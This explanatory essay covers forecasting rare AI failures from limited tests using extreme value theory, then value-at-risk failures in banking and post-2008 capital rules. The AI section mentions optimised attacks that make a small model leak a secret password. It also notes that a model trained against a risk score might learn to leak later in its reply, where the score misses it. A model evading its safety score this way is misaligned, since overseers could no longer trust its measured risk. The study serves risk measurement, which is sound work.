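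They trace such errors to three sources. One is noise in the top scores, which tends to make the fitted line too steep and the forecast risk too high, even when the tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores and a deployment a hundred times the size of the test, the average overestimate is the same as if the deployment were assumed to be 4.6 times larger than it is. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

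Another source of error is curvature. A straight line runs too low if the scores have a heavier tail than an exponential, and too high if the tail is lighter. The last source is a population missing from the data, like the confusing invoice layout, which always lowers the forecast.

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the problem of missing populations. In summer, many lakes have a warm layer above much colder water, and readings from the warm layer alone would not show the sharp drop in temperature between them.

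Fitting the tail to more of the top scores doesn't reliably improve the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum scored real prompts by the length of the chatbot's answer, and separately by its surprisal, which measures how improbable the answer's words are under a small model. They forecast the highest score in a set ten times larger, increasing the number of scores in the fit from 10 to 500. For length, the average forecast went from too high to too low. For surprisal, it was already too high with 10 scores, and the error grew about sixfold. The best number of scores depends on the shape of the tail, which is unknown until the fit estimates it.

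### Making the model easier to forecast

A better formula won't help if common queries contain no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model so that its tail follows the line.

They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest risks in the deployment from the test set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. Training could also reduce this error by making the model consistently dangerous, so they blocked the parts of each update that would raise a prompt's risk.

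In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an optimised attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training on 33 passwords cut the squared forecast error on seven new ones by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less cut the error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

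The results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempt at training destroyed the models' ability to reply, and most answers consisted of asterisks. A gentler version left ordinary replies intact and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

With this approach, nobody has to provoke severe failures in order to count them. But training requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, which the forecast was meant to avoid, so the approach makes most sense when a developer needs many forecasts of the same kind. Training against a score can also make the score less meaningful. A model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, where a score based on the first word wouldn't detect it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

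### A forecast without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness in the original method, its reliance on one harmful sentence written in advance. Their importance sampling estimates cover any answer that a judge considers harmful, and are cheap enough to make for thousands of queries. They used these estimates to forecast the chance that at least one of *n* unseen queries would have a risk above a level τ:

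P(worst risk > τ) = 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*.

Here *F*(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of τ or less. For example, if 5 of 2,318 test queries have a risk above 50%, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 queries will too is about 88%.

Angell and colleagues take *F* directly from the test results instead of fitting a tail, although they present the method as an application of extreme value theory. They confirm in their appendix that they do not rely on the theory's limiting distributions. Their forecasts closely matched the results on unseen queries, which supports counting within the range of the data but provides little evidence about extrapolation.

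The difference matters above the highest risk in the test, where *F* is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of future queries. If none of the 2,318 queries had a risk above 50%, then by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of all queries could still have a risk that high. The chance of at least one such query among 1,000 new ones could be as high as 73%.

The unseen queries were also less new than they sound. Angell and colleagues reused the 7,725 rewrites from their rewording experiment, 25 for each of 309 requests, and describe splitting them randomly, with 30% for testing and 70% for the simulated deployment. If they assigned each rewrite separately, the chance that a given request had no rewrites in the test was only about one in 7,500. Nearly every "unseen" query would then have been a new wording of a request they had already tested, in seven or eight other wordings on average.

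Predicting the risk of new wordings is still useful because rewording alone can change the risk so much. A test on new requests would have to keep all 25 rewrites of each request on the same side of the split.

### How far the line can go

Extreme value theory gives analysts a reason to use a particular family of curves instead of an arbitrary one. It supports a forecast somewhat beyond the highest observed score if future queries come from the same distribution as the test and the test already includes the kinds of query that dominate the tail, but it can't establish either condition. As Engelke and colleagues note, there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee beyond the data requires further assumptions.

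For the payment agent, the forecast soon depends mostly on the assumption about ξ. The following forecasts all pass through the same two points, a tenth-highest risk of 10^-6 and a highest risk of 10^-5 among 1,000 invoices, and differ only in the assumed shape of the tail of the scores.

| ξ | Riskiest of 100,000 invoices | Riskiest of a billion invoices |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7 × 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-4 |
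| 0 | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 4 × 10^-3 | 99% |

Ten scores can't distinguish these cases, because the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 0.3. The forecasts for 100,000 invoices differ by a factor of 60, which is imprecise but might still help a developer decide what to test next. The agent would handle a billion invoices in less than three years, and forecasts for that many range from the worst invoice almost never failing to it almost always failing.

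Assuming that ξ is 0 removes this spread from the forecast but not the uncertainty. Even under that assumption, ten scores determine the slope of the line only to within about a third. Changing the slope by that much while keeping the highest point fixed changes the billion-invoice forecast from 2% to as little as 0.4% or as much as 7%.

A forecast from the line is therefore a point estimate, not an upper confidence bound. Analysts can add an interval for sampling error, but it would still assume the shape of the tail and the absence of unseen populations, and it would not cover a distribution shift. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have tails arbitrarily far apart.

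An alarming forecast is more useful than a reassuring one because testers can check it. If the line predicts a dangerous query among the next 100,000, they can run 100,000 queries and see whether one appears. A low forecast for a billion queries is much harder to check, and it could result from an unrepresentative test as easily as from a safe model. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to record the highest risks after release and refitting the line as they accumulate, so that each forecast would extend less far beyond the data.

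Longer forecasts need larger tests. To forecast a year of the payment agent's 365 million payments without extrapolating more than 1,000 times beyond the data, testers would need to estimate the query-level risk of about 365,000 invoices. At 500 samples per invoice, that requires more than 180 million answers. Jones and colleagues point out that testers could stop sampling early on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, since only the highest scores affect the line.

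## Why did value-at-risk fail in financial crises?

Banks have been forecasting rare losses from short records since the early 1990s, and several crises have tested their forecasts. Their main tool was value-at-risk (VaR). If *L* is a portfolio's loss over a stated period, the 99% VaR is the smallest amount ℓ for which

P(*L* > ℓ) ≤ 1%.

A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. JPMorgan did much to popularise the measure by publishing its method, RiskMetrics, in 1994.

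### How banks computed it

The simplest method assumes that gains and losses follow a normal distribution, which puts 1% of outcomes more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Suppose a $100 million portfolio has a daily standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million. If its average daily gain is close to zero, its one-day 99% VaR is about $2.33 million.

The standard deviation has to come from past prices. RiskMetrics gave the most weight to the latest days, using the rule

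new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)².

A bank with many positions needs to know how closely they move together, as well as the standard deviation of each. Ten positions with a standard deviation of $1 million each have a combined VaR of $7.4 million if they are uncorrelated, but $21 million if every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

Another common method, historical simulation, does not assume a bell curve. The bank takes the price changes from, for example, the last 500 trading days, calculates how each day's changes would affect its current portfolio, and ranks the results. Five days out of 500 is 1%, so the 99% VaR is the sixth-worst loss. This method captures any heavy tail that appears in the window, but it cannot produce a loss larger than the worst one there. The VaR can also fall when a bad loss drops out of the window, even if neither the portfolio nor the market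 has changed.

### The 1996 capital rule

VaR became part of banking law through the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, which later wrote the formula for expected loan losses. The committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) introduced capital requirements for losses caused by movements in market prices. A bank could calculate its requirement from its own VaR if its supervisor approved its model. The standard was a 99% VaR over ten days, as GlobalCapital's *Impact of U.S. Capital Requirements* explained when the American version took effect in 1998.

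A year of trading contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, too few to measure a one-in-100 loss. The rule therefore let banks multiply a one-day VaR by √10, or about 3.16, which assumes that daily returns are independent and equally variable. It required at least one year of price data. The basic capital requirement was the larger of

- the previous day's ten-day VaR, and
- the average ten-day VaR over the last 60 trading days, multiplied by at least 3.

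For the $100 million portfolio, the ten-day VaR is about $7.4 million and the capital requirement about $22 million.

Supervisors could raise the multiplier to as much as 4 if the model did badly in a backtest, which compares a year of daily results with the one-day VaR. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on average on 2.5 days out of 250. A bank with up to four such days faced no increase, and one with ten or more got the full increase. The test was weak, because a bank whose losses exceeded the VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, still had a 44% chance of avoiding an increase. The backtest also counted the days when losses exceeded the VaR but ignored by how much.

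Gerhard Stahl offered a mathematical justification for the multiplier in 1997. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of the outcomes of any symmetric distribution can lie more than 7.07 standard deviations below the average, which is about three times the 2.33 used in a 99% VaR that assumes a normal distribution. Tripling the VaR therefore gives a proved bound for any shape of tail, as long as the distribution is symmetric and the bank has the right standard deviation. The multiplier offers much less protection if the standard deviation is wrong, and none if the bank's VaR is zero.

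### What VaR leaves out

A portfolio can have a VaR of zero and still be risky. Suppose a bank lends $1 million to each of two borrowers. Each has a 0.9% chance of defaulting within a year, independently of the other, and the bank recovers nothing after a default. Each loan has a 99% VaR of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. But the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%, so the two loans together have a 99% VaR of $1 million.

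If the bank instead lends the whole $2 million to one borrower, its chance of losing the full amount rises from about one in 12,000 to one in 111. Yet its VaR goes back to zero, which makes the bank look safer.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. Doubling a portfolio should double its risk, adding cash should reduce the risk by the amount added, and a portfolio that never does worse than another should not count as riskier. VaR meets these three conditions but fails the fourth, subadditivity, which requires that the combined risk of two portfolios never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

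This problem also prevents managers from using VaR to divide a firm's risk limit among its activities, as David Heath pointed out in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*. In the example, two lending desks could each stay within a VaR limit of zero while the firm as a whole had a VaR of $1 million.

VaR also does not measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off, unlike expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst 1% of cases. If the single loan were $2 billion instead of $2 million, its VaR would still be zero. A trader can exploit this by selling insurance against a disaster that has a 0.9% chance of happening. The trader collects premiums in most years and the VaR stays at zero, but the possible payout can be as large as buyers will accept.

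The problem with the two loans is less common in market portfolios. VaR is subadditive if returns are jointly normal. For many heavy-tailed distributions, it is also subadditive far enough into the tail if the shape parameter ξ is below 1. Subadditivity fails mainly for positions that nearly always make a little money and occasionally lose a great deal.

### Estimates from calm markets

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that opened in 1994, bet that small price differences between similar securities would shrink. It earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors but apparently kept its positions as large as before. By August 1998 it had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital it had at the start of the year.

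On August 17, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets that were easy to sell, and the price differences that LTCM expected to shrink grew instead. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, 44% of its remaining capital. In late September, fourteen financial firms put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) found that losses in individual markets were far larger than was probable under conventional models "estimated during more stable periods." LTCM and other firms had also expected their positions in different markets to move fairly independently, but the positions all lost money together. In the earlier example of ten positions, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 almost triples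 the VaR even if no position becomes more volatile.

More data from the same calm years would have made LTCM's estimates more precise but not much more accurate. The fund's borrowing also contributed to its failure, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets regarded excessive leverage, or investing with too much borrowed money, as the main policy problem. A fund with LTCM's models and capital but a tenth of its positions would have lost about $180 million in August 1998, and would probably have survived.

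### Thin tails

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its largest hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Some commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event.

*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often extreme daily losses should occur if returns follow a bell curve. A loss of seven standard deviations or more should occur on one trading day in about three billion years. For 25 standard deviations, the probability on any given day is about 3 × 10^-138, or once in 1.3 × 10^135 years. A loss expected once in 100,000 years is only about 5.4 standard deviations from the average.

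Goldman's losses were too improbable under its model to be bad luck, so the model must have been wrong. Dowd and colleagues argued that bad luck remains implausible even if real losses have heavier tails than a bell curve, because the event would still be practically impossible if its true probability were 10^100 times higher.

A heavy tail can make a much bigger difference than that suggests. Analysts often model daily share returns with Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail (ξ is 1/3). Under this distribution, a daily loss of 25 standard deviations has a probability of about 1.4 × 10^-5, or about once in 300 years. Such a loss would still be remarkable, and several in a row would need some further explanation, but the bell curve understates the probability by a factor of more than 10^132.

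The same two curves give similar VaR figures. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations on the bell curve and 2.62 on the heavy-tailed one, a difference of about 13%. A bank could therefore use a bell curve for years and pass its backtests while learning almost nothing about how wrong the curve was further into the tail.

The bank's estimate of the standard deviation may have been wrong too. If the estimate came from quiet markets and the true figure had since become five times as large as the estimate, a "25-standard deviation" loss would have been a loss of five standard deviations. We can't tell from Viniar's remark how much of the error came from the curve and how much from the standard deviation.

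### Positions that disappeared

The positions that caused the largest losses at UBS hardly appeared in its VaR. The Swiss bank wrote off about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, mainly on securities tied to American mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the causes that UBS had identified in its own investigation, which it summarised for shareholders in April 2008.

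The largest losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt divided into slices, with the lower slices absorbing losses first. UBS sold the lower slices and kept about $50 billion of the "super senior" ones, which absorbed losses last. These had the top credit rating, AAA, and bankers considered them almost free of risk.

UBS hedged some of these holdings with trades that covered only the first 2% to 4% of any loss, then treated them as fully hedged. Its managers saw positions net of hedges, so a holding treated as fully hedged appeared as zero. UBS regarded the super senior positions as "VaR neutral" and left them out of key internal risk reports. Even if these hedges had covered the entire $50 billion, they would have absorbed at most $2 billion of losses. UBS wrote off about $21.7 billion on its super senior CDOs.

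The AAA rating also hid a difference between a CDO's top slice and a company's bonds with the same rating. When the mortgage market deteriorates, losses can quickly use up the CDO's lower slices and reach the top one. Much as in the two-loan example, this small chance of a large loss barely affects the VaR. UBS's stress tests, which estimate losses in imagined crises, did not reveal the danger either. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

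It found no evidence that the people responsible for controlling risk had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it. They trusted their systems, and UBS kept adding super senior CDOs during the second quarter of 2007. The trade publication Risk summarised the bank's own findings in *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, including that the investment bank's dependence on VaR had been "inappropriate."

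In early 2008 UBS removed its American mortgage positions from the VaR calculation, arguing that VaR was a poor measure for assets that were so hard to sell. According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, also in Risk, this cut the reported ten-day VaR from 665 million Swiss francs to 306 million. The argument was reasonable, but UBS still held the positions. Losses exceeded VaR on 11 days that quarter, whereas losses should exceed a 99% VaR on fewer than one day a quarter on average.

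### A model that suited its users

JPMorgan changed its VaR model after the model gave a warning. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, had built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts.

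In January 2012 the office's rising VaR pushed the whole bank above its VaR limit for four days. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month it approved a new model that the office had been developing. The office's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The traders, now well within their limit, kept buying. The net face value of the credit portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March, and the portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

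JPMorgan's own review, published in January 2013, found that staff had run the new model on spreadsheets, copying in data by hand. One formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably made the rate look half as volatile as it was.

The office that needed a lower VaR had built the new model itself, though the model's developers believed that the old one overstated risk. In May, JPMorgan returned to the old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

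### When everyone sells at once

VaR assumes that a bank can observe market prices but not influence them. This is roughly true for one small bank, but not for many large banks that follow similar rules. Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin use the term *endogenous risk* for the danger that market participants create through their own reactions.

They illustrate this with the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed from side to side when it opened in June 2000. A thousand people walking across a bridge independently will almost never step in time. But when the bridge moved slightly, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which brought them into step and made the bridge move more. An estimate that assumed independent walkers would have put the chance of this close to zero, even though it was close to certain once enough people were on the bridge.

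VaR limits can have the same effect on a market. Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same bond, which has a daily standard deviation of 1%. Each is exactly at its VaR limit of $23.3 million. Then:

1. Bad news cuts the bond's price by 5%, so each holding is worth $950 million.
2. Under the RiskMetrics rule, the estimated standard deviation rises from 1% to 1.56%. At that level, the VaR limit allows each fund only about $640 million of the bond.
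3. Each fund sells about $310 million. If every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, their combined sales lower it by another 3.1%, without any further bad news.
4. The formula treats this fall as new evidence of volatility and raises the standard deviation to 1.69%, so the funds have to sell again.

If only one fund had used this rule, its sales would have lowered the price by only about 0.3%. In calm markets, the estimated standard deviation falls and the same limit allows larger positions, so funds are holding the most when a crisis begins.

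Real crises have had some of these features. LTCM's positions made up more than 10% of all outstanding contracts in a few futures markets, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets noted that their size made them difficult to reduce. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that the losses that month probably began when at least one large fund sold its shares quickly, which hurt other funds with similar portfolios and made them sell too. That would help explain why Goldman had extreme losses several days in a row.

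It is hard to say how much VaR contributed to this selling. Lenders who demand more collateral as prices fall can force the same sales even where nobody calculates VaR. LTCM faced such demands in its final weeks. The example of the ten funds shows how a shared VaR rule could make a crisis worse, but it doesn't show that these crises would have been mild without one.

### The case for VaR

Defenders of VaR say that critics blame it for failing to estimate the size of extreme losses, which it was never meant to do. By definition, daily losses should exceed a 99% VaR on 1% of trading days, or two or three times a year. A bank needs stress tests and other tools to judge how large those losses might be.

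On ordinary days, many banks' VaR figures were too high. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 days of trading at Canada's six largest banks. Losses should have exceeded the 99% VaR on about 74 of those days but did so on only two. The paper attributed the difference to the banks' caution and their underestimation of the benefits of diversification.

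However, a VaR that is too high on most days can still be far too low in a crisis. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found in 2002 that most of the six large American banks they studied also had conservative VaR figures. But the losses that exceeded VaR sometimes did so by a wide margin, and they tended to cluster, particularly around the Russian crisis of 1998. The banks' average record was good partly because the sample contained so many quiet days.

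Defenders also argue that misuse is not a flaw in the statistic. UBS would have had a higher VaR if it had not counted a 4% hedge as a complete one. JPMorgan's old model produced its warning in January 2012, before most of the losses, and the bank would have lost much less if it had cut the portfolio instead of replacing the model. This argument is a fair defence of the arithmetic but a weaker one of using VaR to set limits and capital requirements. Both uses give a bank a reason to prefer a low figure, and the bank chooses the data, model and hedges that determine it.

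A ceiling on the face value of UBS's super senior positions would not have depended on any of those choices. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission observed that such a ceiling would have compensated for the weakness in the risk figures, but most of the bank's business lines didn't have one.

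## What happened when banks were given limits that ignore the risk estimate?

After the 2008 crisis, regulators changed the capital rules for banks. They replaced VaR in stages with better estimates of rare losses, and they added limits that a bank can't loosen by lowering its estimate.

### A better estimate

Banks' trading losses in the crisis far exceeded the capital the rules required. In July 2009 the Basel Committee therefore told banks to calculate a second figure, stressed VaR, from a year of heavy losses, and to hold capital against both. The $100 million portfolio in the earlier example had a one-day VaR of $2.33 million. If its returns would have been three times as variable in the crisis year, its stressed VaR is about $7 million. That figure stays the same when markets calm down and the ordinary VaR falls. The trade website DerivSource reported that the committee estimated its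 2009 changes would raise average capital requirements for most trading by two to three times.

Like VaR, stressed VaR did not account for the size of losses beyond the 1% cut-off. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) acknowledges that this rewarded banks for taking rare but severe risks. The committee's next standard, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, uses expected shortfall instead.

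Expected shortfall at 97.5% is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. It equals the average of the VaR at every confidence level from 97.5% to 100%:

ES = (1 ÷ 0.025) × ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*,

where the integral runs from 0.975 to 1.

The bank that lent $2 million to one borrower with a 0.9% chance of default had a 99% VaR of zero. Its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, was $720,000. Those cases consist of 0.9% in which it loses $2 million and 1.6% in which it loses nothing, so the average is 0.9/2.5 of $2 million. A $2 billion loan would have an expected shortfall of $720 million. Unlike VaR, expected shortfall is also always subadditive.

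But the bank has to estimate the 0.9%. If its model puts the chance of default at 0.09%, the expected shortfall drops to $72,000, and a few years of punctual repayments are not enough to tell which figure is right. If a bank wrongly records a position as fully hedged, as UBS did, the position's calculated expected shortfall is zero as well.

The same problem affects market prices. For a heavy tail with shape parameter ξ between 0 and 1, expected shortfall far into the tail is about VaR ÷ (1 − ξ). That is 1.25 times VaR when ξ is 0.2, twice VaR when ξ is 0.5, and five times VaR when ξ is 0.8. Banks have little data to tell these cases apart, because the worst 2.5% of a year's separate ten-day periods is less than one period.

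Changing the measure from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall also makes fairly little difference. On a bell curve, the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. On the heavy-tailed curve from the Goldman Sachs example, the VaR is 2.62 and the expected shortfall is 2.91.

Other parts of the new standard may matter more, because they restrict what a bank can assume. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank must search for its worst twelve months in a record going back at least to 2007. It must also assume that some positions take up to 120 days to sell or hedge, instead of ten. For a portfolio of only 120-day positions, this multiplies the expected shortfall by √12, or about 3.5.

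The standard also limits how much credit a bank gets for diversification. Suppose a bank has an expected shortfall of $1 million in each of five classes of risk, such as shares and currencies. If losses in the classes are independent and follow bell curves, the combined expected shortfall is about $2.2 million. It can't exceed $5 million, however the classes move together. The rule takes the average of the two, $3.6 million, so an error like LTCM's about correlations would do less damage. Where prices are too scarce to model a risk, the bank must propose a stress scenario. If its supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank must use the maximum possible loss.

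### A limit on size

The leverage ratio is a bank's tier 1 capital divided by its total exposure, and the international minimum is 3%. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. Total exposure covers everything on the balance sheet and some commitments that are not on it. A bank with $3 billion of tier 1 capital can therefore have at most $100 billion of exposure, however safe it believes its assets are.

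This limit, like the payment agent's $500 account, can be set without estimating the probability of failure. But unlike the account, it grows with the bank's capital and does not cap any single position.

The older risk-based rule multiplies each asset by a risk weight and compares the total with the bank's capital. A government bond might have a weight of 0% and a company loan 100%. Suppose two banks are the same size and the rule requires each to hold capital equal to 6% of its risk-weighted assets.

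| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Average risk weight | 20% | 75% |
| Risk-weighted assets | $20 billion | $75 billion |
| Capital under the risk-based rule (6%) | $1.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Capital under the leverage ratio (3%) | $3 billion | $3 billion |

Each bank must meet the higher of its two requirements, so Bank A needs $3 billion and Bank B needs $4.5 billion. If Bank A's supposedly safe assets lose 2% of their value, the loss is $2 billion. That would wipe out a bank with $1.2 billion of capital but not one with $3 billion.

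### Floors and imagined crises

The output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under the Basel agreement of December 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard method gives $80 billion and the bank's models give $40 billion, the bank must use $58 billion. Halving the estimate, as JPMorgan's new VaR model did for one office, would leave a bank's requirement at most 27.5% below the standard figure. The standard weights are still estimates of risk and can be wrong, but the bank can't adjust them.

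A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a specified disaster, such as a deep recession with a crash in property prices, without requiring anyone to estimate how likely that disaster is. The Federal Reserve runs such a test on the largest American banks and uses the results to set part of their capital requirements, so a bank can't dismiss a harsh scenario as unrealistic the way UBS did.

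Stress tests avoid one estimate but need others, because someone has to choose the scenario and models have to estimate the losses it would cause. In the June 2026 test, the banks' total capital fell less than in any year since a 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). Either stronger banks or a milder scenario could explain that result. In September the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to seek comments on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Public comment may expose mistakes in the models, but it also lets banks regularly argue for gentler assumptions.

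### Which ratio predicted bank failures?

The best-known evidence for simple limits comes from *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012). They took about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with assets above $100 billion at the end of 2006, and checked which capital ratio distinguished the 37 that later failed or needed government intervention from the rest.

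The failed banks' leverage ratios were significantly lower than the surviving banks', by an average of 1.2 percentage points, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. When Haldane and Madouros put both ratios into one statistical model, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure. An even simpler measure, the stock market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the official risk-weighted ratio.

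They attribute this to how much banks must estimate to calculate the risk weights. A large bank's VaR model can have several million parameters, typically estimated from less than five years of data. With so many parameters and so little data, the model fits chance patterns in past data that won't recur.

But Haldane and Madouros found the opposite among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, while the leverage ratio did not do so to a statistically significant degree. One possible reason is that small banks hold simpler assets, whose risks are easier to estimate. Another is that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, and some may have responded by buying riskier assets, which would have made the ratio a weaker predictor of failure.

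To test the effect of scarce data, they also built a model of American bank failures based on five indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity. They fitted it to random samples of banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than any of its indicators alone, and worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. With 1,000 banks, it did better than giving every bank the same chance, but still worse than liquidity alone.

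Later work mostly supports the split between large and small banks. Xi Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, analysed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was a better predictor than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, while both mattered for smaller ones. Aikman et al. (2021) found that simple indicators such as leverage often beat more complex ones in predicting which large banks would fail. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, found that the risk-weighted ratio did better under some conditions.

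These studies all draw on the same crisis, and the large-bank sample contains only 37 failures. They also test whether the leverage ratio predicted failure, rather than whether requiring a higher ratio would have prevented it. A low ratio may have been a sign of a reckless bank, and forcing such a bank to raise its ratio might not make it careful.

### How banks respond to a flat limit

A bank that must hold capital equal to 3% of all its assets, whatever their risk, has a reason to replace safe assets with riskier ones that earn more. Bank A, with an average risk weight of 20%, could raise that average to 50% without needing more capital, because the risk-based rule requires more than the leverage ratio only above 50%.

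Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, found a small response of this kind in a large sample of EU banks. A 2018 presentation by Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang put the increase at 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points in the ratio of risk-weighted to total assets, which would take Bank A from 20% to at most 22.5%. They concluded that the extra capital outweighed the extra risk, and that a leverage requirement would make highly leveraged banks significantly less likely to fail.

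Banks can also move business into areas a rule doesn't cover. A leverage ratio that counts only balance-sheet assets leaves out many guarantees and derivatives, so the Basel version includes some of them. Model-based rules have the same weakness. The Basel Committee's 2019 note describes how banks could reclassify positions as trading or lending, whichever required less capital.

Sometimes the business leaves the banks altogether. US rules made banks deduct mortgage servicing rights above a set threshold from their capital, and nonbank lenders have long dominated the mortgage market. In 2026 regulators proposed replacing the deduction with a fixed risk weight, which they expect to bring banks back, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. The deduction was probably not the only reason banks withdrew, but where it did drive them out, it only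 moved the risk to other firms.

### Treasuries and the 2025 change

A flat limit can also make a bank avoid the safest assets. The United States long applied a stricter version, the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, to its largest banks. It required capital equal to 5% of total exposure for the whole group and 6% for the subsidiaries that take deposits.

Suppose a bank is already at the 5% limit and wants to hold $10 billion of US government bonds (Treasuries) to trade with customers. The risk-based rule might require almost no capital for them, but the leverage ratio requires $500 million. If shareholders expect a 10% return on that capital, the trading must earn $50 million a year, or 0.5% of the position. Trading Treasuries often earns less than that, so the bank may decline.

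In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors sold so many Treasuries for cash that dealers struggled to absorb them, and the Federal Reserve had to buy on a huge scale. Critics of the leverage ratio argue that it had discouraged banks from buying Treasuries. The Federal Reserve was concerned enough to exclude Treasuries from the ratio for a year. But the sales were exceptionally large, and dealers also cut their positions when their own risk estimates rise, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble the leverage ratio caused.

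Regulators lowered the limit in November 2025. Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, a Federal Reserve staff memo, that a leverage ratio works best as a backstop, and that this one had often determined how much capital banks held. The new rule keeps the 3% minimum but replaces the fixed addition with half of one version of the capital surcharge that each large bank faces for its importance to the financial system. A banking group with a 2% surcharge now needs 4% instead of 5%. For deposit-taking subsidiaries, the addition can't exceed one percentage point, so their requirement falls from 6% to at most 4%.

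The staff estimated that this would reduce required capital by $13 billion, or less than 2%, for the groups and by about $219 billion for their subsidiaries, nearly all of which must stay within the groups. Opponents said the change would weaken the banks without helping the Treasury market. The staff acknowledged that banks could now borrow more to buy assets whose risk the other rules understate, including some with a risk weight of zero. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had lost heavily on government-backed bonds when interest rates rose.

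The regulators decided not to permanently exclude Treasuries from the ratio. The limit is lower, but it still treats all assets alike, so nobody has to decide which ones are safe enough to exclude.

Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman said that by October 2026 banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasuries (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). This supports the claim that the old limit had held them back, but it doesn't show that they would keep buying in a panic like that of March 2020.

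### The Basel rules in 2026

Ten years after the Basel Committee published its expected shortfall standard, the United States had still not put it into effect. Hong Kong has, according to HKMA's *Market Risk Capital Charge* (2025). American regulators proposed a version in 2023, met heavy opposition from critics who thought it too strict, and started again in March 2026. The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for December 10, 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

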